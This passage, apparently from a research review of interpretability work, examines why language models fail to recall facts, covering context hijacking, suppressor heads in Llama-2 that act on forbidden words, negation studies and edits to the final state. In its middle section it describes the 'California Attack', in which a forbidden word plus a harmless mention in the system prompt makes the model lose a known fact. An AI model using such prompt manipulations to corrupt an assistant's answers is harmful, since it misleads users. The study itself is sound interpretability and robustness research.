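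For questions about the languages people speak, Jiang and colleagues replaced the false answer with the name of a country, for example "French" with "France", and the score still rose. So copying a word from the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

They also reversed the test by writing "Do not think of" before the true answer. This lowered the score, meaning the true answer won more often. If the instruction caused errors by disturbing recall in general, it should also have caused errors when it named the true answer. Instead, naming either answer made it win more often, as the priming explanation predicts.

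Later results show that models don't ignore "not" altogether. *Memory vs. Context?* compared "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Poland is not London" and measured how often each Pythia model preferred the false capital. Adding "not" made no real difference in the smallest model (96% and 97%), but in Pythia-12B it reduced the figure from 51% to 9%. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, without "not", Pythia models of every size preferred it on 85 to 97% of prompts.

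### Recall as associative memory

Jiang and colleagues explain hijacking by comparing a language model to an associative memory, which uses a set of clues to retrieve an item. On this view, "Eiffel" and "Tower" are clues to Paris, while "Chicago" is a clue to Chicago even in a sentence that says the Eiffel Tower is not there.

They make this precise with an artificial task in which each token stands for a list of $m$ yes-or-no concepts. The model sees a set of tokens that tend to share concepts with a hidden answer and has to name that answer. A transformer with a single layer can solve this by averaging the tokens in the context and scoring each candidate $t$ by how many of them are close to it:

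$$s_t=\sum_{t'\in N(t)}\alpha_{t'}$$

Here $\alpha_{t'}$ is the share of context tokens that are $t'$, and $N(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one concept. (The formula assumes that the token vectors are orthogonal and that attention is uniform.)

In an example with three concepts, the correct answer is 000 and a rival is 111. If the context is 100, 010, 001 and 011, three of the four tokens are one concept away from 000 and the other is one concept away from 111, so the correct answer scores 0.75 and the rival 0.25. Adding 011, 101 and 110 to the context puts four of the seven tokens one concept away from 111, so the rival now scores higher, at 0.57 to 0.43.

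The correct answer keeps all its original clues in this model, and nothing acts against it. It loses because the rival has gained more clues. The correct answer's score falls from 0.75 to 0.43 only because the same three clues are now part of a longer context. A researcher who tracked that score alone might mistake this dilution for suppression. The example also accounts for the effects of repetition and related words, since both add clues to the rival.

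Jiang and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind can reach an arbitrarily low error rate if the context is long enough and contains no random tokens. They also trained one-layer transformers on the task and replaced the learned value matrix with the one from their theory. Accuracy didn't fall much, so the trained models seem to use a similar method.

Real models have many layers and can use word order, but the artificial task leaves out both. Because the task cannot represent "not", it fits the smallest Pythia model better than Pythia-12B. It also has no counterpart to copy suppression.

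Hijacking itself is good evidence for priming, but the efficacy score compares only two answers. In principle, the mention of Chicago could also trigger a component that lowers "Paris". Comparing "Paris" with a third city, such as "Rome", would help settle whether this happens.

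## Forbidding the correct answer and the California Attack

When Jiang and colleagues put "Do not think of" before the true answer, the models they tested became more likely to give it. Llama-2-7b-chat behaves very differently when an instruction forbids it to say the correct answer. Wang and colleagues used such instructions to study suppression. With a ban, the researchers know in advance which answer the model should make less likely, so they can look for the components responsible.

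### What a ban does to the correct answer

The system prompt, which comes before the user's message, contains the developer's instructions to be obedient and to answer truthfully in one word, followed by "you are not allowed to say the forbidden word California". The user's message is the unfinished sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. The facts come from CounterFact, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that Llama-2 answered correctly when no word was forbidden.

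A competing prompt forbids the correct answer, "California", so answering truthfully conflicts with obeying the prompt. A non-competing prompt forbids a wrong answer instead, such as "Florida". Both prompts contain a ban, so comparing them mostly cancels out the general effect of having one.

On average, forbidding the correct answer divided its odds by more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one, a fall of at least 6.9 in log-odds. A 1,000-fold drop would take "California" from 96.3% to about 2.5%. Mentioning the correct answer in the competing prompt could also prime the model to say it, but any priming must be much weaker than the effect of the ban.

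A wrong answer to a competing prompt is weak evidence about ordinary recall failures, because the instructions rule out every correct answer. But the experiment shows that Llama-2 can make a well-supported correct answer much less likely, which the suppression explanation requires.

### First-order patching

The final state of Llama-2-7b-chat at the last token is a sum of 1,057 component outputs. To score component $i$, Wang and colleagues took this sum from the non-competing run and replaced only that component's output with its output from the competing run:

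$$s_i = \mathrm{LO}_a\Big(r_i(p_c)+\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big)-\mathrm{LO}_a\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_{nc})\Big)$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_{nc}$ are the competing and non-competing prompts, and $r_i(p)$ is the component's output on prompt $p$. $\mathrm{LO}_a(x)$ is the log-odds of the correct answer $a$ when the model decodes $x$ as its final state. The score measures how much the component suppresses the answer because of the ban. A score of −1 means this one replacement lowers the answer's log-odds by 1.

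The method is "first-order" because it ignores the component's effects on later components. Self-repair therefore can't mask a suppressor's effect, but the method also misses earlier components that help a suppressor identify the forbidden word.

Wang and colleagues found that the components act only somewhat independently, so the sum of their scores approximates the total effect. The sum would be exact if the components acted like independent pieces of evidence.

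The 35 highest-ranked components, 28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers, are enough to reproduce the full effect of the ban. An earlier version of the study, described in Wang and colleagues' workshop abstract, put the number at 41 and found that the top 15 produced about 80% of the effect. The number hardly depends on model size, although the largest model has several times as many components as the smallest. The earlier counts were 37 for Llama-2 13B and 38 for Llama-2 70B, and a later count for the 70B model was 34.

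Some of the other 1,022 components of the small model also affect the result, consistently raising the forbidden answer's log-odds. Suppose all the suppressing components together lower its log-odds by 10 and the opposing ones raise them by 3, for a total effect of −7. The strongest suppressors would reproduce the full effect once their scores added up to −7, leaving another −3 of suppression uncounted.

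A component can also have a negative score without lowering the correct answer's own logit, since raising the logit of "San" also lowers the log-odds of "California". Distinguishing these two effects requires examining each component's output.

Wang and colleagues did this for the most important attention heads but not for the seven MLPs, because little earlier work had reverse-engineered MLPs. Those MLPs might raise alternatives as well as lower the forbidden answer. The late MLPs that Yan and Jia studied in list questions did both.

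Late in the project, Wang and colleagues also found that their software library had converted Llama-2 incorrectly, so its logits differed significantly from those of the original model. The converted model still wrote coherent text, which is why they hadn't noticed the error earlier. They reran the experiments with corrected code and got essentially the same results.

### What the suppressor heads attend to

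The suppressor heads gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% elsewhere. But attention alone doesn't lower a word's score, which also depends on what a head writes after attending to the word. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rana found almost the same attention to the forbidden word whether the model obeyed the ban or broke it.

Wang and colleagues applied a head's output matrix to the whole vocabulary and ranked the words by how much the head would lower them. Some heads, but not all, lowered whatever they attended to. The heads also differed in which words they attended to, with some favoring certain categories, such as countries. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a collection of messy heuristics rather than a simple algorithm.

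It is less clear how these heads find the forbidden word. A head's attention to a word depends on the match between a query, computed at the last token, and a key, computed at that word. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ban changes the query to match "California". If it did, using the query from the non-competing run should reduce attention to that word, but swapping the two runs' queries didn't change the attention. Changing the position encoded in the key made no difference either. They concluded that the heads must find the word in some other, perhaps more complicated way.

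The swap doesn't rule out copy suppression. In copy suppression, the query carries the word that the model is about to predict. Both runs ask about the same bridge, so both queries presumably carry "California", and exchanging them would change nothing. Swapping in a query from a question whose answer is another state would be a better test. If the heads do copy suppression, their attention to "California" should then fall.

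Wang and colleagues at first reported that the suppressor heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, which would fit copy suppression. They later withdrew the claim that the heads favour correct answers over all other words. They had searched exhaustively for the words that attract the most attention from these heads, and they used the results to build an attack.

### The California Attack

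The top suppressor head attends strongly to "California" and much less to "floor". Wang and colleagues therefore forbade "floor" and put "California" in a harmless place. The attacked system prompt describes the model as an obedient assistant "from California" and is otherwise unchanged.

Forbidding "floor" should not affect the answer to a question about a bridge. The model answers correctly without the two extra words, but with them its top answer becomes "San Francisco", as Wang and colleagues also show on their slides. They then restored the output of one suppressor head to its value from the normal run, which recovered some of the lost probability.

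| Run, with "floor" forbidden | Probability of "California" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 96.3% | 3.26 |
| "from California" added | 17.7% | −1.54 |
| "from California" added, one head restored | 37.3% | −0.52 |

The attack lowers the log-odds by 4.80, which divides the odds by about 120. In log-odds, it is about 70% as strong as an average ban on the correct answer. Restoring the head recovers 1.02 of the 4.80, or about a fifth. Percentage points distort such comparisons and make the share look like a quarter (19.6 of 78.6). The share would probably differ if other heads had been restored first, since the components aren't fully independent.

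This error is a recall failure, unlike the answers to competing prompts. The model has stored the fact, since it answers correctly without the two words, and nothing in the prompt forbids the correct answer.

Priming predicts that mentioning "California" will raise its score, as mentions did in most of the experiments in the previous section, but here a mention sharply lowers it. When Wang and colleagues ablated the top suppressor head during the attack, "California" became the top answer again, as the suppression explanation predicts. The attack is therefore the clearest example so far of a component causing a model to miss a fact that it otherwise recalls.

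The other four fifths of the shift remain unexplained. Other suppressor heads probably cause much of it, since the effect of a ban is spread over many components. But mentioning "California" could also prime "San Francisco", much as Jiang and colleagues found that mentioning "France" made "French" more likely. Replacing "from California" with "from the Bay Area" would help separate these effects, because it keeps the association with San Francisco but removes the word that the heads are supposed to suppress.

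It is also unclear whether the attack needs a ban, since every published example forbids a word. Wang and colleagues say that the heads misapply the ban on "floor" to "California", but heads that do copy suppression would make "California" less likely even if the prompt forbade nothing. Deleting the sentence about the forbidden word would show which explanation is right.

If no ban is needed, similar errors could occur by accident. For example, a company might describe its assistant as working for the state of California, and a customer might then ask which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. We can't tell from the study how common such errors would be, because it reports a few hand-made examples rather than a success rate. The mechanism is unlikely to explain errors on questions where the prompt doesn't mention the correct answer, as in most tests of recall.

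Wang and colleagues found a second attack by looking at the words that the suppressor heads suppress most. They described the model as an assistant "to Trump" and asked who the 45th president of the United States was. The top answer changed from "Trump" to "Great". The original attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 when they forbade the word "table".

### Which answer takes over

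The attack doesn't always produce "San Francisco". On a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat hosted by the company Replicate, the same prompt produced "Bay". One reader objected that this made no sense, except that "Bay" and "California" are related. In *All of Tony Wang's Comments + Replies*, a page of posts from the forum LessWrong, Wang, a co-author of the study, guessed that "Bay" is the second-most-likely answer on the hosted copy and that the attack removes the most likely one. On the researchers' own copy, the second-most-likely answer is "San Francisco", which is also what the model outputs under attack.

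We would expect this if the attack lowers only the logit of "California". The hypothesis would also explain why the replacement can be strange. The model would output "Bay" only because it had the next-highest logit.

Wang immediately gave a counterexample. If the prompt forbids "cat" instead of "floor", the attack makes the hosted copy answer "San Francisco". If "Bay" were always the hosted copy's runner-up, the attack should have produced "Bay" again.

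The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the runner-up can depend on the whole prompt. Forbidding "cat" might put "San Francisco" second even without "from California". If the two candidates are nearly tied, a small change could reverse their order. The hosted copy may also have built its prompts slightly differently, and the researchers couldn't reproduce its behaviour. If it sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely one, a single output wouldn't show which candidate ranked first.

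The example about Trump is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. "Great" doesn't look like the second-best answer to a question about who was president. It might have ranked second as the start of a reply such as "Great question", or the mention of Trump might have made it more likely because of his campaign slogan. Seeing how the candidates ranked on the normal prompt would help decide between these explanations, but the write-up gives only the top answers.

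A proper test would compare each attacked prompt with the same prompt without the mention, keeping the forbidden word the same. Let $p_v$ be the probability of candidate $v$ on the normal prompt and $p'_v$ its probability under attack. If the attack lowers only the logit of the correct answer $a$, then for every other candidate

$$p'_v = p_v\,\frac{1-p'_a}{1-p_a}$$

For the bridge, the fraction is 0.823/0.037, or about 22, so every alternative's probability should rise by a factor of about 22. If "San" started at 2%, it should end at about 44%, and an alternative at 1% should end at about 22%. If "San" rises much more than the others, something besides the fall of "California" is raising its probability.

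That extra help could come from suppression rather than priming. A head that writes against "California" will also lower the logits of tokens with similar unembedding vectors, perhaps including other states. "San" could then rise relative to "Texas" even though nothing promoted it. To check this, a researcher could patch only the suppressor heads' outputs from the attacked run into the normal run. If the old runner-up becomes the top answer, these heads are sufficient to produce the replacement. If "California" falls but a different candidate wins than in the full attack, the mention must also influence the choice in some other way.

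The test would need many facts and several irrelevant forbidden words, and the model would always have to choose its most likely token. Researchers could also run it on competing prompts, where the ban itself makes the correct answer less likely. The useful result would be how often the new answer already ranked second on the matched prompt.

Other settings suggest that the answer may be "often, but not always". A model can suppress one answer and promote the next in the same run, as in the list questions that Yan and Jia studied. When Dotsinski and colleagues weakened a false answer, sometimes the true answer won and sometimes a third candidate did, but they didn't report which one had been second.

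### Does the attack make the mechanism unintelligible?

Wang and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the whole suppression mechanism but failed. They suggest that the mechanism may be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems that one can predict only by simulating them in full. They present the attack as evidence for this, because a complete explanation of how the model obeys bans would also have to cover such quirks.

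Arditi drew the opposite conclusion in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, another collection of LessWrong posts. Studying the heads led the researchers to the attack and let them correctly predict its effect. This looks like they understood the mechanism, even if the mechanism is a poor one.

Wang replied that Arditi is right if "understanding" means predicting some non-trivial behaviour. But if it means a description that always predicts the most likely next token and fits into a 100-page paper, Wang argued, the attack suggests that no such understanding is possible. The attack works on only some prompts, and Wang doubts that a rule for predicting which ones would fit into 100 pages.

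Arditi's point seems stronger for explaining why recall fails. An explanation of an error has to identify what kept the model from giving the correct answer, even if it can't predict the model's output on every prompt. The experiments on the top suppressor head partly identify this.

Modest differences in the attack's strength could also explain why it seems unreliable. To displace "California" from first place, an attack must lower its logit by at least the selection margin, which is never smaller than the log-odds of 3.26. An attack that lowered the log-odds by 3 would leave "California" in first place at about 56% and would appear to have failed, while one that lowered them by 4.8 would probably succeed. Measuring the change in log-odds on each prompt, instead of recording only the answer, would show whether the underlying effect is more regular.

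Another reader thought the mechanism might look messy because the task is unusual. A model has probably seen few instructions to answer a question without using the correct word, so it may be reusing components that serve a more general purpose. Wang agreed that the task is unnatural but pointed out that this is true of most things people ask language models to do.

### Components that oppose the ban

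Wang called the components that raise the forbidden answer "Waluigi components", after the Waluigi effect, the idea that training a model to have some property also makes it easier to bring out the opposite property. On this interpretation, the components work against the instruction.

Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the copy suppression study by McDougall and colleagues, doubted this. In GPT-2, heads that seemed to suppress the right answer on one task were adjusting the model's confidence more generally. Conmy suggested that the Waluigi components might do the same. They might raise a forbidden word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, for example, but never be able to make the model output it.

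That change would be about 4.6 in log-odds, nearly as large as the effect of the whole California Attack. A component could therefore get a high score for opposing the ban without changing any answer. The average scores are consistent with both interpretations. It would be more useful to check whether these components oppose the ban more strongly on the prompts where the model breaks it.

### Larger and newer models

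Wang and colleagues couldn't find a similar attack for Llama-2-70b-chat, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they suggest that larger models may use cleaner mechanisms. But their search was limited. They made no concerted effort on Llama-2-70b-chat, which needed several expensive processors and had little support in their software. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on LessWrong, suggested searching for an attack on a compressed version that would fit on one processor. The researchers couldn't look for words that attract suppressor heads in the two GPT models because they had no access to the models' internals. An attack built around one model's heads might not transfer to another model, even if that model has the same weakness.

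These models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a replication of the California Attack on a newer model. Later work has instead studied how newer models process bans in general.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used prompts that give a topic and then forbid a related word, such as farm animals without "sheep". They disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. Between 15 and 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of what they call rebound, a rise in the forbidden word's probability. 29.7% of heads lowered that probability and 26.7% raised it. The heads that lowered it most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17.

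This supports the earlier finding that a ban engages components on both sides and that a small number of them account for most of its effect. The rebound itself is harder to interpret, because Mann and colleagues' main measure compared the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text. A word may be more likely just because the prompt has recently mentioned it, whether or not the prompt forbids it. A better control would mention "sheep" equally recently without forbidding it. Their other comparison, with a prompt that omits the ban, doesn't solve the problem because that prompt also omits the word.

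Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a forbidden concept disappears from a model's internal states when the model avoids it. They trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in the states of Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept much more reliably than one the prompt hadn't brought up. This was also true when the prompt described the concept without naming it, so the classifiers weren't merely detecting the word.

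In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal from a directly named forbidden concept, measured at the last token, peaked in the first few layers and then faded. When a prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it, the signal stayed high through the later layers. This difference is consistent with late suppression but doesn't establish it, since a classifier can detect a concept that doesn't influence the next token.

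Total attention to a concept was slightly lower when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt simply mentioned it. But some heads in the middle layers attended more to the forbidden concept, most clearly head 4 in layer 14. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that specialised heads handle forbidden concepts, which would be consistent with the suppressor heads in Llama-2. They didn't measure these heads' outputs, so the heads could be making the forbidden word less likely, making it more likely or only keeping track of it.

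## How prior strength and suppression combine

A ban can fail because the forbidden answer was very likely to begin with, or because the ban did little to make it less likely. Telling these apart requires measuring the answer's probability on the same prompt with and without the ban. Rana measured both for 2,500 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt has an obvious one-word completion, such as "bush" for "A bird in the hand is worth two in the", and the ban forbids that word. The prompts cover facts, idioms, common sense and more open-ended sentences.

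### The violation curve

The unconstrained probability $P_0$ is the probability that the model's first word is the target word $X$ when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0=\sum_{s\in S(X)} p(s)\,\big(1-p(\text{letter or digit next}\mid s)\big)$$

Here $S(X)$ contains the spellings of $X$ with different capitalization and with or without a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words that begin with $X$, such as "bushes". $P_1$ is the same probability with the ban in the prompt, and Rana calls the drop, $P_0-P_1$, suppression. It measures the ban's total effect, whichever components cause it.

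Rana sampled 16 answers to each banned prompt, 40,000 in all, and fitted a curve to the share that contained the forbidden word:

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The curve predicts violations in about 6% of samples when $P_0$ is 0.1 and about 39% when $P_0$ is 0.9. The observed rates follow it only roughly.

| $P_0$ | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
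|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The rate barely changes between 0.4 and 0.8 and doubles above 0.8. Part of the mismatch may arise because the prompts aren't evenly spread within each range.

The ban lowers the log-odds of strong answers more than those of weak ones, and the model obeys more often than not even at the top of the scale. A 10% answer falls to 6%, a reduction of about 0.5 in log-odds. The same reduction would leave a 90% answer at about 85%, but the curve puts it at 39%, a reduction of about 2.7. Copy suppression would have this effect, because copy-suppressing heads respond most to words that the model is already predicting. However, the curve averages over many prompts, and the ban's effect on individual prompts varies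 widely.

### Equal priors, different outcomes

In the highest range of $P_0$, the model's most likely answer under the ban was the forbidden word on 438 prompts and something else on 465. A strong prior therefore makes failure more common but doesn't guarantee it. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and 0.19 when it failed. From a starting probability of 0.95, these falls would leave 0.05 and 0.76. Comparing only prompts in the same range, across all five ranges, the average fall was 0.63 smaller in failures.

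Part of this gap follows from how Rana defines failure. The ban works only if another answer overtakes the forbidden word, which is impossible while the word's probability is above 0.5. A word that starts at 0.95 must therefore lose at least 0.45 for the ban to succeed, and it usually loses less when the ban fails. Some gap would appear even if chance decided which bans worked. Still, 0.05 and 0.76 are both far from the point where the top answer changes, which suggests that the ban often either removes most of the word's probability or leaves the word well ahead.

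Explaining the difference requires a measurement that separates the two groups without using the final probability. Rana looked for one in the model's internal states.

### The last six layers

With the logit lens, successes and failures diverge in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. Direct logit attribution gives the contributions of each layer's attention and MLP to the forbidden word's logit. In the last layer, for prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the averages under the ban were:

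| Outcome | Attention | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban worked | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Ban failed | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same for both groups of prompts. The difference therefore seems to come from how the model processes the ban, not from how strongly these layers normally support the word.

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit in both cases, but the MLP accounts for most of the difference between them, about 2.8 of 3.2 logits. That difference may still originate earlier, because the MLP reads a state to which earlier components have already written. If they have weakened the forbidden word, the MLP may have less to amplify. These figures are also raw contributions to one logit, so they don't show how much the MLP raises the forbidden word relative to other answers.

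Activation patching tests the late layers more directly. Rana ran 250 prompts with the ban and replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. Patching had almost no effect up to layer 17, because later layers could still read the ban from other positions. Beyond layer 17, the effect depended on the outcome.

| Replacement after layer | Change in the word's probability, successes | Change in the word's probability, failures |
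|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

In successes, removing the ban's effect brings the forbidden word back, with a jump after layer 25, as expected if the late residual stream carries the suppression. Giving the model the unbanned state after layer 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, although the ban's full effect on these prompts was 0.38. The last two layers could therefore remove most of the word's probability by themselves. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single attention layer accounts for the full effect.

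In failures, removing the ban's effect made the forbidden word less likely. The ban had raised the word's probability, which is priming. However, the patched prompts overrepresent failures with weak priors. Rana chose 25 failures from each range of $P_0$, so only a fifth came from the highest range, compared with 70% of all failures. Replacing the state after the last layer reproduces the model's output without the ban, so the change in probability there is $P_0-P_1$. In high-$P_0$ failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average, so that change would be positive. The choice of prompts therefore partly explains the opposite directions.

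### Priming and override failures

Rana calls a failure "priming" if the ban raised the word's probability, and "override" if the ban lowered it by more than 0.1 but the model still gave the word as its top answer. The same changes in probability also occur when the ban works, so counting successes as well as failures gives a better picture of how often each kind of failure occurs.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures (624) | Successes (1,876) |
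|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |

Priming was about twice as common in failures as in successes. It is the typical failure when $P_0$ is low. This is almost inevitable, because an unlikely word's probability usually has to rise for it to become the top answer. Some of the rises may be noise, since running the same prompt in a different batch changed its probabilities by a median of 0.003, enough to turn a tiny fall into a tiny rise.

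In override failures, suppression occurs but isn't enough to put another answer first. Strong suppression is more common in successes, as expected if suppression makes bans work, so strong suppression alone doesn't predict failure.

The threshold of 0.1 also underestimates suppression of very likely words. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the log-odds by 2.4 but counts as little change, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.44 lowers them by only 0.4 and counts as suppression. Some of the 33% of failures with little change could therefore be classed as override failures if suppression were measured in log-odds.

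Rana also tested a signature based on attention. If naming the word draws attention to it and away from "do not", the model might produce the word. The last position attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why bans fail. Combining it with the probability signature didn't help, since 94.1% of failures and 94.4% of successes met at least one of the two criteria. Without the figures for successes, either rule would have made priming look like the cause of nearly every failure.

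### Do other models behave the same way?

These measurements come from one author's study of one model giving one-word answers. The internal measurements cover only the first token of each word, although the main results were similar for the 1,071 words that are a single token. An independent replication would be particularly useful because the study's first version contained errors, but none seems to exist. Several groups have studied related instructions in other models.

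The closest study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the same answer for 37 to 71% of the questions they answered correctly without "not". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for 40%. Some of these repetitions may be reasonable guesses that "not" was a typo, since few people would ask such a question. On average, the six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it originally. This agrees with the violation curve, although the relationship varied between models.

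A third factor was a preference for particular replacements. Models often gave the same answer to many negated questions of one type. If a model's usual replacement is "Paris", it may do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain but badly when asked what is not the capital of France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models repeated the answer they were told to avoid more often when it was also their usual replacement. This baseline preference can make a model fail to follow the instruction even when $P_0$ and the suppression are the same.

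Yoon and colleagues also found that suppression still occurred in failures but was weaker. One attention head in Google's Gemma 3 12B normally gives about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". With "not" in the question, that share fell to 8.6% in successes but only to 17.2% in failures. The attention result in Qwen is compatible with this because it concerned a different part of the prompt and averaged over layers. Averaging can obscure the effect of a few important heads, as Ramnauth and Scassellati found for forbidden concepts.

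Strengthening the mechanism corrected some failures. In a set of failed cases, doubling the changes that "not" caused in 256 MLP neurons reduced repetition of the original answer from 100% to 58.6%, while removing what five attention heads read from the answer-identifying words reduced it only to 94.9%. This supports the larger role that Rana found for MLPs. The neurons also seem to suppress the original answer. On questions the model already answered correctly, doubling their changes lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the replacement by only 1.1.

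It is less clear why confident answers resist negation. Yoon and colleagues found no sign in the attention paths they tested that the model retrieves these answers more strongly, which would be the obvious explanation. In all four models, these paths gave the original answer slightly less support on average in failures than in successes, and in three of the models the difference was within the margin of error.

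Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found that an instruction can shift a model towards the correct answer without shifting it far enough. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. Negation shifted the logit difference in the right direction for 95 to 98% of prompts, but the correct answer had the higher logit for only 45 to 58%. On this measure, the shift was too small far more often than it was in the wrong direction.

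Zhou and colleagues' results on attention look quite different from those in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where late attention pushed against the forbidden word. When they stopped attention heads in all layers after a middle or late one from attending to most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, including from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that these heads promote associations such as "frog" for "amphibian", much as in context hijacking. The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. A ban names the exact word to avoid, so a copy-suppressing head can suppress it directly, whereas "amphibian" only suggests "frog".

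Zhou and colleagues also question whether suppression is the main way that models process negation. They decoded attention outputs in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model label the words. For over 80% of examples, at least one layer's output promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For just over 30%, at least one layer's output suppressed words related to the negated concept. These labels are a rough measure. Promoting "solid" would reduce the probability of "oxygen" without lowering its logit, and a fall from $P_0$ to $P_1$ could happen in the same way.

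Bans seem to work better when the model has more freedom in what to say. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two models played the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related words. Gemma 3 4B avoided the related words on 91.2% of 194 cards when they were banned, compared with 34.0% when they were not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed the ban on 97.4% of cards when it could reason first and on 72.2% without reasoning. A model describing something has many alternatives to any forbidden word, but it has no equally good replacement for the banned answer to a question with only one correct answer. The Taboo models also had to avoid five words at once, so an easier ban does not explain the high rates.

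Mann and colleagues tested nine models for rebound. In most of them, forbidden words became more probable, at least briefly, soon after the ban, but in gpt-oss-20b they showed little or no increase. Priming by a ban may therefore depend heavily on the model, and the 27% rate measured in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may not hold for other models.

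## Editing the final state of failed answers

Researchers can induce errors with bans or misleading contexts, but most wrong answers arise without either. Ruscio and Thompson studied these ordinary errors by editing the final state. No layer comes after that state to compensate for an edit, so the edit's effect on every logit can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Ruscio and Thompson used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions after seeing three solved examples. They later repeated the experiments on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

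An answer counts as a failure if the correct first token doesn't have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. The eight models failed on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions. Many of these are probably encoding failures, since small models won't have stored every obscure fact. The rule also counts a few correct answers as failures, because it checks for only one standard name for each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 358 failures began with the first token of another accepted name.

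### Readable answers that lose

The logit lens identified the correct token in 23 to 42% of failures, using the earlier test, which compares that token with up to eight answers to similar questions. A tuned reader identified it in 33 to 43%, and a classifier trained to pick the correct answer from the candidates did so in 27 to 31%. All three methods used only layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model.

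Some of these successes are luck, because with eight competitors a random guess would put the correct token first 11% of the time. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained the same classifier on random labels, and it flagged 10 to 15% of failures. The classifier trained on the real labels flagged 14 to 21 percentage points more in every model, so some failures contain information about the correct answer. All three readers agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures.

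A readable answer may never have had the highest score, because it is compared with candidates from other questions, which needn't include the wrong answer the model eventually gave. For example, "California" could outscore eight other states at a middle layer while "San" scored higher still. Readability is therefore weak evidence that the model ranked the right answer first and then suppressed it.

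Information about the correct answer can also reach the output even when the model answers wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the correct answer is A on half of all prompts and B on the other half, and the final state encodes which. The logit of A is always 0, while that of B is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct, so the model always answers A. On every error, a classifier can identify B from the final state, but a classifier can also do this from the logits, because B's logit is higher whenever B is correct. The model makes these errors only because it has a constant baseline preference for A.

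### Raising the answer and lowering the rival

The main edit raises support for the correct answer to a level that is typical when the model succeeds. Let $u_a$ be the correct token's unembedding vector scaled to length one, and let $T_a$ be the median support for the correct token among the model's successes. The edited state is

$$h' = h + (T_a - \langle h,u_a\rangle)\,u_a$$

Support for the correct token is now exactly $T_a$. Any other token's logit also changes if its unembedding vector is not orthogonal to $u_a$. Suppose all unembedding vectors have length one, the correct token "California" has support 8, "San" has support 10 and the target $T_a$ is 12. The edit adds 4 to "California". If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.25, it also adds 1 to "San", so "California" now leads 12 to 11.

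A second edit sets the strongest rival's support to the median for rivals in successful runs. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson moved the final state equally far in a random direction. They measured how often each edit put the correct token first.

| Models | Correct answer raised | Rival lowered | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight main models | 83–92% | 3–8% | 86–97% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.0% | 1.2% | 67.3% |
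| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.9% | 1.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 2.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 5.9% | 77.6% |
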